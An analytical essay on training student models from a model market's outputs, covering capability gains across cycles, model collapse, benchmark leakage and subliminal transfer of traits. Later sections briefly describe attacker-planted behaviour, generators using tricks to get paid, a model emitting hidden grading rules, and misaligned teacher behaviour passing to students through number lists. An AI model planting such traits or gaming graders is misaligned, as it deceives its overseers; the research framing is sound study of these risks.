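A model whose score rises from 42% to 58% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers test which is true by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If training raises the score for one attempt but not for 20, the model could probably already find the extra solutions and now needs fewer attempts to do so.

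Costello and colleagues' results mostly fit the second explanation. After the first round, the 2B model's score for one attempt rose by another 5 points, but its score for 20 attempts rose by only 0.2. The first round, however, raised the score for 20 attempts by 7 points. On CodeContests, the number of problems that the 2B model solved at least once in 50 attempts rose from 8 to 13 of 140 and then fell to 11. These counts are too small to show a trend.

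The wider dispute is about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt, but worse when each had many, which suggests that training had concentrated existing ability and discarded some of it. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. So training can probably both concentrate existing ability and add new ability, and which effect dominates depends on the tasks and the length of training.

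It is also hard to separate gaining a new ability from making an existing one more reliable. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 2% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If training raises the rate to 1 in 20, that chance becomes about 64%. A researcher would record this as a new ability even though the original model could already solve the problem on rare occasions, and the difference hardly matters to a customer.

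If training only makes a student more reliable, repeating it cannot take the student beyond the problems it could already solve with many attempts. ORO's student solved about 18 percentage points more of the test problems with eight attempts than with one, so better selection from its own answers might add up to that much. Bansal and colleagues treat this gap as room for further training. To improve much beyond it, the student would have to learn from other generators or from new data.

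### Measuring a second cycle

To show that capability compounds, a network needs a test that stays the same across cycles. ORO has not had one in regular use since it switched to ORO Bench. It could still fairly compare the original Qwen model, the first student and the second student by running them on the same hidden problems with the same tools. A network should also write some new problems each cycle and give them to the old students, in case the fixed test has leaked into the training data.

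Leaderboards are a poor way to measure whether capability compounds. In 2026 ORO replaced its chart with one that shows the highest winning score so far. The old chart had dropped when a champion raced again and scored lower, which ORO considered misleading. But the new chart can rise even when agents haven't improved. If an agent always has a 70% chance of solving each problem, and each race has 60 problems, its highest score after ten races will on average be about 79%.

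A fair test also requires equal compute. A network that runs three cycles uses about three times as much compute as one that runs a single cycle, so it should be compared with a single cycle that uses the whole budget. The trainer could use the extra compute for more attempts per problem, a stricter filter or a larger student. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* shows that repetition can beat adding more examples, but it did not give the two approaches equal budgets for writing solutions.

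The control without the market is a student that trains on its own filtered answers, and it also has to run for the same number of cycles. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the 2B model reached 52.5% after training on 2,000 of its own correct solutions and 54.0% after training on 2,000 from the 9B model, a difference that could be chance. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report that a model that learned financial reasoning from its own answers scored as well as one that learned from a stronger teacher. They work at CTGT, which sells such models.

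To test whether capability compounds, the network could run the second cycle twice, once with the first student among the generators and once without it. Everything else should stay the same, including the other generators, the tasks and the starting model. The difference in score between the two new students would measure the effect of including the first student. If Fortytwo instead trains a new Rust model on more data from newer models, it won't be able to tell which change helped.

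Small gains take a lot of questions to detect. Suppose the old student is right with probability $p_1$ and the new one with probability $p_2$, and the two answer separate sets of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

questions. For a rise from 43% to 45%, this is about 9,700. ORO's two held-out sets had 165 problems between them.

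Giving both students the same questions, known as pairing, reduces the number considerably. A question that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better, so only the questions on which they differ add noise. If they differ on a share $d$ of the questions, and the gain is $\delta$, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If only the new student is right on 11% of questions and only the old one is right on 9%, then $d$ is 0.20 and the test needs about 3,900 questions. With 6% and 4%, it needs about 2,000. Successive students that start from the same model will usually agree on most questions, so a paired test suits them. Averaging several attempts per question also helps, because some of the disagreement comes from random sampling.

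Later cycles are much harder to judge because their gains are smaller. In the simple model, a student that starts at 43% gains 6, 3 and 1.5 points over three successive cycles. Without pairing, detecting those gains would take about 1,100, 4,400 and 17,400 questions per model. A network could easily keep paying for cycles long after they had stopped helping. Comparing the latest student with the original takes fewer questions because the total gain is larger, but it doesn't show whether the latest cycle was worth running.

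The trainer should therefore choose a stopping rule before the first cycle. A reasonable rule is to stop when two cycles in a row each gain less than 2 points over the control, or when the share of problems solved in many attempts starts to fall. The rule should also cover which student to keep, since the last one may not be the best. In Fortytwo's single training run, the score on its own test peaked at 0.50 and fell to 0.44 by the final version. With 225 test examples, that fall could be partly noise, and choosing the highest-scoring of five equally good versions could make it look up to 4 points better than it is. A final set of questions that nobody has used to choose between versions would give a fairer score.

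## Loss of accuracy and diversity over repeated cycles

Shrinking gains are a mild problem, because a trainer can stop when further cycles no longer help. But repeated training on generated data can also make a student worse than its predecessors, a problem researchers call model collapse. Rare answers usually disappear first, while the average score holds steady or improves, so a trainer may run several harmful cycles before noticing.

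### How rare answers disappear

Suppose one answer in a thousand uses an unusual but correct method, and a trainer collects 1,000 answers. The chance that none of them uses the method is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A student that faithfully copies a training set without the method will never use it, so the method can't reappear if the next training set comes entirely from that student.

A method that survives the first round can still vanish later. With 1,000 new answers each round, the chance that it has disappeared is 63% after three rounds and 84% after ten. Its average share across many experiments stays at one in a thousand, because in the few where it survives ten rounds, it has become about six times as common on average. Collecting more answers makes losing the method much less likely. With 5,000 answers, the chance of losing it in the first round is only 0.7%.

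In a market, customers or validators usually supply the questions, so rare questions keep arriving even when the student can no longer answer them. If models write the questions, as on subnet 18, which made new prompts by rewriting old ones, the questions can become less varied too, though this isn't certain. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model that repeatedly rewrites text without any training, and notes that the variety of sentences may even increase.

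Sampling also reduces the spread of numerical properties, such as answer length. Suppose a property follows a normal distribution, and each new model fits a normal distribution to 100 samples from the previous model. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is, on average, 99/100 of the previous model's variance. After 100 rounds, the average variance is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the original.

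Most runs do worse than this average, because a few runs in which the variance grew pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the average variance doesn't fall, but a typical run still loses nearly two thirds of its variance over 100 rounds. This is because the variance changes by a random percentage each round, and a fall and a rise of the same percentage leave it lower than it started. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that in this setting collapse happens in practically every run unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the trainer keeps the old data.

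Larger samples do not fix every error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two sources of error besides limited sample size. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. For example, a normal distribution fitted to data with two separate peaks puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, so the next model learns from examples that hardly occur in reality. Such errors can widen the range of a model's outputs as well as narrow it.

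Selection can reduce diversity much faster than either. If a filter removes the 10% of outputs furthest from the centre of a normal distribution, the rest have 62% of the original variance. After ten rounds of filtering and refitting, less than 1% is left. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples a round, would leave 90%. Low sampling temperatures also remove unusual outputs, even if the trainer filters nothing.

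### The 2024 warning and the dispute over it

Most of the public alarm about model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a replacement dataset of the same size by continuing passages from the articles, and they fine-tuned the next model on that. They repeated this for nine generations. Later models predicted real text less accurately and sometimes wrote nonsense, as when the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours after being given a passage about medieval architecture.

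In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, and the damage was minor. Most of the later dispute is about which version is more realistic.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in published research, some of which conflict. Some researchers use the term to mean that variety shrinks to nothing, others that error grows without limit, and others that a model does worse than it would have with real data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions unlike real training, such as discarding all earlier data. This objection is fair for companies that train on the whole web and keep their old datasets, but a small network that deletes last month's answers and trains on this month's would be closer to the *Nature* experiment.

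### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that language, image and molecule models collapsed when each round's new data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data. They also proved that adding the data keeps the error bounded in linear regression.

Estimating a single number shows why. Suppose one batch of data gives an estimate with error variance $v$. Under replacement, each model starts from the previous estimate and adds an independent error, so the variance is $tv$ after $t$ models. Under accumulation, batch number $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the pool, so its error has only $1/k$ of the effect. The total variance is

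$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v.$$

After 100 models, replacement has multiplied the error variance by 100, while accumulation has raised it by less than two thirds.

Accumulation also preserves variety. For a normal distribution refitted to $n$ new samples a round, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, quote a proof that the average variance never falls below a share

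$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of the original. With 100 samples a round, this is 98%. The table compares it with other ways of assembling the training set in the same example.

| Training data in each round | Average variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 outputs of the latest model | 37% |
| 90 outputs and 10 fresh real examples | 95% |
| 50 outputs and 50 fresh real examples | 99% |
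| Outputs of the latest model only, with 100 more each round | 95% |
| All data since the start, with 100 new outputs each round | 98% |

The last two rows use training sets of the same size, so most of the advantage of accumulation in this example comes from having more data rather than from keeping the original examples. Accumulation makes the training set 100 times its original size by round 100, which may be too large for a network with a fixed budget.

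Adding fresh real data in each round limits the build-up of errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses diffusion models that train on a share $\alpha$ of fresh real data each round. If each round adds only a small error, the effect of an error made $m$ rounds ago is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. With 10% real data, an error still has 35% of its original effect after five rounds, and equal errors in every round build up to about 5.3 times a single one. With 50% real data, they build up to only 1.3 times. In a test over 20 rounds, the outputs scattered widely with 10% real data, spread somewhat with 50% and stayed stable with 90%.

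These results assume that errors in different rounds are mostly random. Accumulation works less well against a bias that always points the same way. If every new batch is off by one point relative to the model that produced it, the errors add up as $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, which grows without limit. Accumulation still slows the damage, because the sum is only about 4 points after 100 models, compared with 99 under replacement. More complicated models can fail faster. As Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Barzilai and Shamir showed that without certain regularity conditions, collapse under accumulation can happen arbitrarily quickly, even if the original data stays in the training set.

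In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues reached a seemingly much more pessimistic conclusion, that even a tiny fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. Suppose a trainer estimates a number by averaging examples with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them come from a model whose answers are too high by 1. The estimate will be too high by 0.01 however many examples the trainer collects. The squared error can't fall below 0.0001, which is what 10,000 real examples would give. A million real examples would give a squared error 100 times smaller.

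An error of 0.01 counts as collapse if the definition compares the model with one trained on the same amount of real data, but it may not matter to anyone using the estimate. Both results can be right because Dohmatob and colleagues hold the synthetic share and its bias fixed as the data grow, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues study unbiased errors that become diluted.

Filtering can remove some of the bias. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng and colleagues trained models to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and to summarise news. Training on unfiltered outputs made the models worse, but using a verifier to select outputs prevented this, even when the verifier was imperfect. According to Qiao and colleagues, the summaries were selected by their overlap with reference texts. These references are real data, so the filter brings outside information into each round even if the training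 set contains only generated text.

### Closed loops in a network of models

Most of this research concerns one model learning from its own outputs. In a market, a student may learn from a generator that learned from another student, and their owners may not know it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) identifies which models collapse in a network of models that learn from each other.

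An arrow from model A to model B means that B trains on A's outputs. Real data has no incoming arrows, and neither does a model that its owner has stopped updating. In each round, every other model discards its old training data, receives new outputs along its incoming arrows, and is refitted to the combined set. All the models are meant to learn the same thing, and the outputs are not filtered.

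Wu and colleagues compare each model's error with the error it would have if it trained on the same amount of real data. If the ratio grows without limit, the model has collapsed. They proved that this happens in two cases: when no chain of arrows leads to the model from an unchanging source, and when the model learns, directly or through others, from a model that no such chain reaches. The proof covers linear regression and, for large samples, a wide class of other statistical models.

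A frozen copy of GPT-4 would count as an unchanging source, although it makes mistakes. Models trained on it keep its mistakes but don't drift further with each cycle. Two generators that learn only from each other do drift, because nothing corrects their errors. A third model that learns from one of them will eventually collapse too, even if it also trains on plenty of real data.

Letting one model learn from one more teacher can destabilise a whole network. Wu and colleagues simulated five models, the first of which never changed and served as a teacher for the rest. After 50 rounds, no model's error was more than five times what real data would have given. They then let the first model learn from the second, which had no other teacher, so the two formed a closed loop that fed the other three. Every model's error grew steadily relative to what real data would have given, and the largest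 ratio passed 80, even though one of the five was still receiving real data. Image generators tested on two standard datasets showed the same pattern, with quality stable in the first network and declining in the second.

The theorem shows which models collapse but not how fast. Suppose a closed loop has built up an error variance of $50v$, where $v$ is the error variance of one fit to real data. A student that takes 10% of its data from the loop and the rest from real data has an extra error variance of $0.1^2 \times 50v$, or $0.5v$. If it takes half its data from the loop, the extra error variance is $12.5v$. A small closed loop among the generators would therefore do little harm over ten or twenty cycles, though the student would still collapse in the limit.

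A market like Bittensor probably has some unchanging or independently trained sources, since outside developers keep releasing models. The risk of losing accuracy and diversity is greater in a subnet whose operators all fine-tune on one another's answers. The trainer usually can't see which operators trained on whose answers, so adding data from a known outside source is more practical than trying to trace every such connection.

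### Which links make models alike

Models can avoid collapse and still become nearly identical. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu et al., 2025) studies this in a linear regression setting where every model learns from every other. In this setting, sharing can make the models both more accurate and more alike. This makes sense if the models differ mainly because of random errors, which sharing averages out. But if they differ because each has learned something the others haven't, sharing can erase part of that knowledge.

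In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study whether models in a network eventually stabilise, and how different they still are when they do. Each model has its own source of real data. In each round, it trains on that data and on outputs from other models, in proportions set by the links between them.

Whether the models settle depends on how strongly a small change in one model's outputs affects the next. If a change is multiplied by 0.8 on the link from one model to another and by 1.1 on the link back, it shrinks to $0.8 \times 1.1$, or 88% of its original size, after going round the loop once. With factors of 0.9 and 1.5, it would grow to 135%. Wei and colleagues proved that the network returns to its resting point after small disturbances if a combined measure of all these effects is below 1. A single loop that amplifies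 changes is enough to break this condition, even if changes shrink everywhere else in the network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable.

The long-run diversity depends on how well connected the models are. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of generated data relative to real data, so $\lambda = 9$ means 90% generated. If the links run equally in both directions and every model reproduces the average of its training data, then

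$$\text{output diversity} \le \frac{\text{diversity of the real data}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}.$$

Diversity here is the variance between the models' average outputs. The number $\mu_2$ is small when the network splits into groups with few links between them, and larger when outputs flow freely between all the models.

If every model draws its generated data equally from the whole network, $\mu_2$ is 1. With 90% generated data, only $1/10^2$, or 1%, of the original variance remains. If the models are instead split into two equal groups, and each model takes 99% of its generated data from its own group and 1% from the other, $\mu_2$ drops to 0.02 and the variance between the two groups falls only to $1/1.18^2$, or 72%, of its original value. Within each group, the models still become almost identical.

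Subnets with different tasks resemble such groups. A trainer who pools answers from many subnets can benefit from their differences. But returning the same student to every subnet links the groups strongly, which is likely to make the next training set less varied. Returning a student only to the subnet it specialises in would preserve more variety. Within a subnet, a rule that makes every operator build on the published winner acts like dense links between operators.

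Wei and colleagues tested the theory with four image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When all four had the same real data, a higher share of generated images lowered quality in every network they tried. In another experiment, one model had real images of all ten classes, and the others had only two or three each. The models generally became more alike when they used more generated images or were more densely linked. Each CIFAR-10 setting was run only once, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

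When the models with different data trained separately on their own outputs, their diversity stayed high because they were becoming unstable and making different mistakes. A trainer who tracks only the differences between models could easily mistake this for useful diversity.

### Validators who share one standard

A model can lose diversity even when all the old data is kept, if the filter always prefers the same kind of answer. Qiao and colleagues studied a trainer who generates many examples, keeps those closest to a fixed target, adds them to all the earlier data and refits the model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the average output moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. The decline in variance follows a power law, fast at first and then slower.

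With the filter that drops the most extreme 10% and a fixed centre, accumulating data leaves about 45% of the original variance after ten rounds and 20% after 100. Replacing the data each round would leave less than 1% after ten. Accumulation therefore delays the loss considerably, but each round's additions are still less varied than the pool they came from.

Qiao and colleagues also tested filters on image generators. They divided the real images among ten parties so that each had a skewed selection, and used these selections to filter the generated images. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure in which lower is better. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, random selection gave a distance of 106. Two of the filters did worse, at 115 and 116, and a third gave 102. Combining the ten parties' references lowered the distance to 85 with one method and 71 with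 another.

The filters worked better when each party had a representative sample. All three beat random selection on a dataset of faces, perhaps because faces vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers left the original training images out of the growing pool. Including them would probably have slowed the decline.

In a market, validators take the place of these parties. Suppose 90% of answers use method A and 10% use method B, and both methods are equally correct. The validators share a standard that accepts 60% of the A answers and 40% of the B answers. If each round's generators reproduce the mix accepted in the previous round, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by 1.5 each time. The preference would have little effect in one round, but method B falls from 10% to 1.4% after five rounds and 0.2% after ten.

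Validators with different preferences would help only if the trainer used their scores separately. If half of them prefer B as strongly as the other half prefer A, and half the training set comes from each side's accepted answers, method B's share rises slightly, to 10.6%, in the first round. Yuma Consensus works against this because its cap on scores stops validators with a minority of the stake from raising method B's score on their own.

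A trainer could instead collect the validators' individual scores, if they keep them, and choose some of the answers each validator scored highly. But Qiao and colleagues warn that if most participants share a bias, combining their references can impose it on everyone.

Exact checks are safer. A test suite accepts both methods if both produce working programs, so it doesn't push the market towards either. If the trainer then keeps only the shortest or cheapest programs that pass, it again pushes the market towards one method.

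The standard can also drift if the filter learns from earlier outputs. Zhang and Chen studied a simple version of this, in which a program uses labels from earlier models to choose the variables that a statistical model may use. In a test with 71 observations of 4,088 genes, the selected genes moved further and further from those that real labels would have selected. Refitting the final model with real labels didn't correct this, because the relevant genes were no longer available to it. Similarly, if a network retrains its judge on each new student's answers, the judge could start rejecting good answers before training, and better training afterwards wouldn't recover them.

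### What to keep and what to measure

A trainer should include some of the original data in every training set, at a share that does not shrink as generated data accumulates. For a market, the most useful original data is probably human-written answers, real program failures and questions from actual users. The first batch of market outputs is a weaker substitute. It can stop the students from drifting indefinitely, but it preserves the generators' mistakes.

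Using fresh real data in each cycle is better than reusing the same examples. A set of 1,000 real examples has a 37% chance of missing a case that occurs once in a thousand, and if the case is missing, reusing the set will never add it. Starting each student from the original open model instead of the previous student also makes sense, since the original may retain rare knowledge that the intermediate students have lost.

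Average scores can hide a loss of accuracy on rare cases. Suppose 2% of a test consists of rare cases, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. The overall score drops by only 0.8 points, well within the noise of a 1,000-question test. On a separate test of 200 rare cases, the same fall would be about nine standard errors. The trainer has to write that test before the first cycle, while the rare cases are still easy to find.

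Counting the outputs in each category can also miss a loss of diversity. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on small mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, with noise added to the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned other items into borderline bags while making real-looking bags rarer. A programming network could likewise produce a steady number of solutions labelled "recursive" that no longer use recursion properly.

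Xie and Hu recommend watching the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and the number of distinct short phrases in its outputs. Both tend to fall as the most common tokens become more probable. These measures should always be paired with a test of accuracy, since a model that produces random errors also scores high on variety.

The best direct evidence that falling entropy is an early sign of collapse comes from *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang repeatedly trained language models on their own text and measured their entropy on a fixed set of real examples. In all five runs on children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value before the model visibly collapsed, with a median lead of two rounds. But Zhang counted a collapse as visible only when perplexity on real text reached five times its lowest value. Most trainers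 would notice the problem much sooner, so the practical warning time is probably shorter.

A run with GPT-2 shows both the value of entropy and its limits.

| Round | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
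| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real data, perplexity improved for two rounds while entropy was already falling, so a trainer looking only at perplexity would have seen no problem. Entropy fell below its halfway mark of 1.74 only in round 4, when perplexity had doubled, so the steady decline was a better warning than the threshold. With 10% real data, entropy fell below the same mark in round 2, but the model recovered. Because a low value can be a false alarm, the trainer should check the trend and performance on rare cases before deciding.

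Zhang also built a controller that reduces the model's exposure to generated data when the warning signs appear. The controller prevented collapse, but so did fixing the exposure at the controller's average level, 27%, and the fixed level gave slightly better perplexity (10.9 against 11.9). A network that can't measure the warning signs reliably may do just as well with a conservative fixed limit, but that limit is hard to choose in advance, since Zhang took the 27% from the controller's results.

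Testing many limits over many cycles would take a lot of computing, so Zhang, Du and Luhan trained models for single rounds from different starting mixtures and used the results to forecast the risk of losing a rare case after six rounds. For nine of ten simple generators, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, they were off by 16.4. Single rounds take much less computing than complete chains, but the experiments used only 128 training examples a round, so a network would have to check the forecasts at its own scale.

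Models become harder to repair after more rounds. Zhang took one of the story models after two, four, six and eight rounds and briefly trained each version with 0.5% real data. Perplexity ended at 64, 57, 92 and 124, respectively. Four times as much training with 10% real data brought all four versions to between 37 and 41. A network without that much real data to spare should keep every earlier student and its training set, so it can go back to the last good version.

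## Contamination that generated data carries into the student

A student can stay accurate and varied over many cycles and still learn things its trainer did not intend. These include the answers to its own tests, a teacher's quirks, behaviour that an attacker planted, and tricks that a generator used to get paid. Most of them leave the average score unchanged or raise it, so the trainer has to check for each one separately.

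### Generators that have seen the test

Public tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval have been on the web for years, and a generator that has memorised their questions can reproduce them in the market's answers without its operator knowing. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reported an early case in which CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset written by a GPT model, contained several test problems.

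*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to find memorised test questions. The tester gives a model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after its answer. A model that has memorised the test may write other questions from it. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one of the original problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

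When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This drop probably overstates how much leakage inflated its score, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, but it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not recited. It also solved all six HumanEval problems it had not recited. It may have memorised some of these questions without reciting them, so only new questions can measure its ability.

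Hidden tests can leak too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro output grading rules that weren't in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these rules could be good guesses. When prompted to list its instructions for a music task, the model output the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks list typical ranges. Guessing doesn't easily explain the increase over its predecessor, though. A trainer who collects full trajectories from such a generator would pass the hidden rules on to the student.

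Filtering the training text may not be enough either. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on GPQA questions, including ones from the test, and then had them answer unrelated instructions. Qwen3-0.6B scored 31.3% on GPQA Diamond after training on those answers, and 26.3% after training on a clean teacher's answers. The difference is about ten of the 198 questions, which could be chance.

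Their evidence from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, is stronger. The teacher trained only on the practice questions and then wrote only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists scored 56.3%, compared with 47.4% for one trained on lists from a clean teacher. Since the teacher hadn't trained on the test questions, the gain came from a skill passing to the student rather than from a leaked test. The Gemma students in the same experiment gained almost nothing. But if number lists can carry what a teacher learned from practice questions, they can probably carry some of what it learned from test questions. The trainer therefore needs to know what each generator trained on, which few operators can say.

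### Reworded questions and fresh ones

Most filters look for matching text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for example, searched rewritten web pages for any ten-word overlap with a test and flagged at most 0.057% of the documents. This suggests that verbatim copies were rare, but this kind of search can't find a test question that a model has paraphrased.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded benchmark questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They used embeddings to find the closest matches and had a judge check them. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

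Their definition is broad. A training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, and many MBPP problems are routine tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of Python code would contain. The effect on scores is more worrying. When they fine-tuned models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions with no counterpart in the training data.

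Removing the copies of each test question doesn't make a test fair if the training set still contains other questions from the same source. The student learns how that kind of question works, so its test score is misleading unless customers ask similar questions. A related test from a different source helps show whether the gain extends beyond that kind of question. Spiesberger and colleagues mostly found no gain on related tests, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one they paired with MuSR, so that test had little power to detect a gain.

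For a market's own problems, the standard precaution is ORO's rule of keeping all versions of a problem together, in either the training set or the test set. Splitting versions at random would leave almost every test question with another version of the same problem in the training set. If each problem has five versions and 80% of all versions go to training, the chance that a test question's other four versions all land in the test set is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%.

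Finding the groups is the hard part. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used two similarity searches to find candidates and a judge to confirm them. This removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. In two tests with planted contaminated examples, the judge caught 87.5% in one and 79.1% in the other. If it caught 80% of the real ones, about 5,000 would have remained, plus any that the searches missed.

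Freshly written problems avoid the search. *AlgoBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming problems from different years, in their original form and in a modified one. On the originals, its score fell from 82.4% for problems from 2020 to 63.8% for those from 2024. On the modified versions, it fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%, which suggests that the larger drop did not occur simply because newer problems are harder. GPT-4o's training data ends in 2023, so the 23-point gap between original and modified problems from 2024 probably arose because the modifications made the problems harder. Memorisation would then account for about 15 points of the 38-point gap for problems from 2020.

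Once somebody sends a fresh problem to the generators in a market, it is no longer fresh, because up to 256 operators can save it, train on it and sell answers based on it. The trainer should therefore never send the market the problems used to test the student, and should run the student on them privately.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also trained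 teachers to behave badly in many situations, and these teachers passed on the bad behaviour even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect was strong when teacher and student started as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this. In simplified form, let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to changes in its weights. The trait changes those outputs by $Jd$. If a student with the original weights takes a small step of size $\eta$ to match them (by squared error), its own weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

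$$d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the text is about, the training step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student towards that change if the trait has altered the outputs at all. This isn't guaranteed for a model with different weights, because the same change in outputs may correspond to a different change in weights.

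Gisler and colleagues tried the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about subjects such as microscopes. A judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to dolphins. Students trained on the rest preferred dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gap was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect varied widely between animals. The preference for eagles rose by 11 points, and the preference for each of the other three animals rose by less than 4.

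The same channel can carry useful skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved by about 17 points at counting letters after training on a better teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on that teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's.

### How much an unlike student is protected

Later experiments found that traits can pass between different models, though usually much more weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none.

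Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small Pythia models on teachers' number lists and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
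| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and some of the largest effects between unlike models appeared after the student had trained long enough to damage its language. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights. At least for small models, this rules out the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which attributes the effect to training with low-rank adapters.

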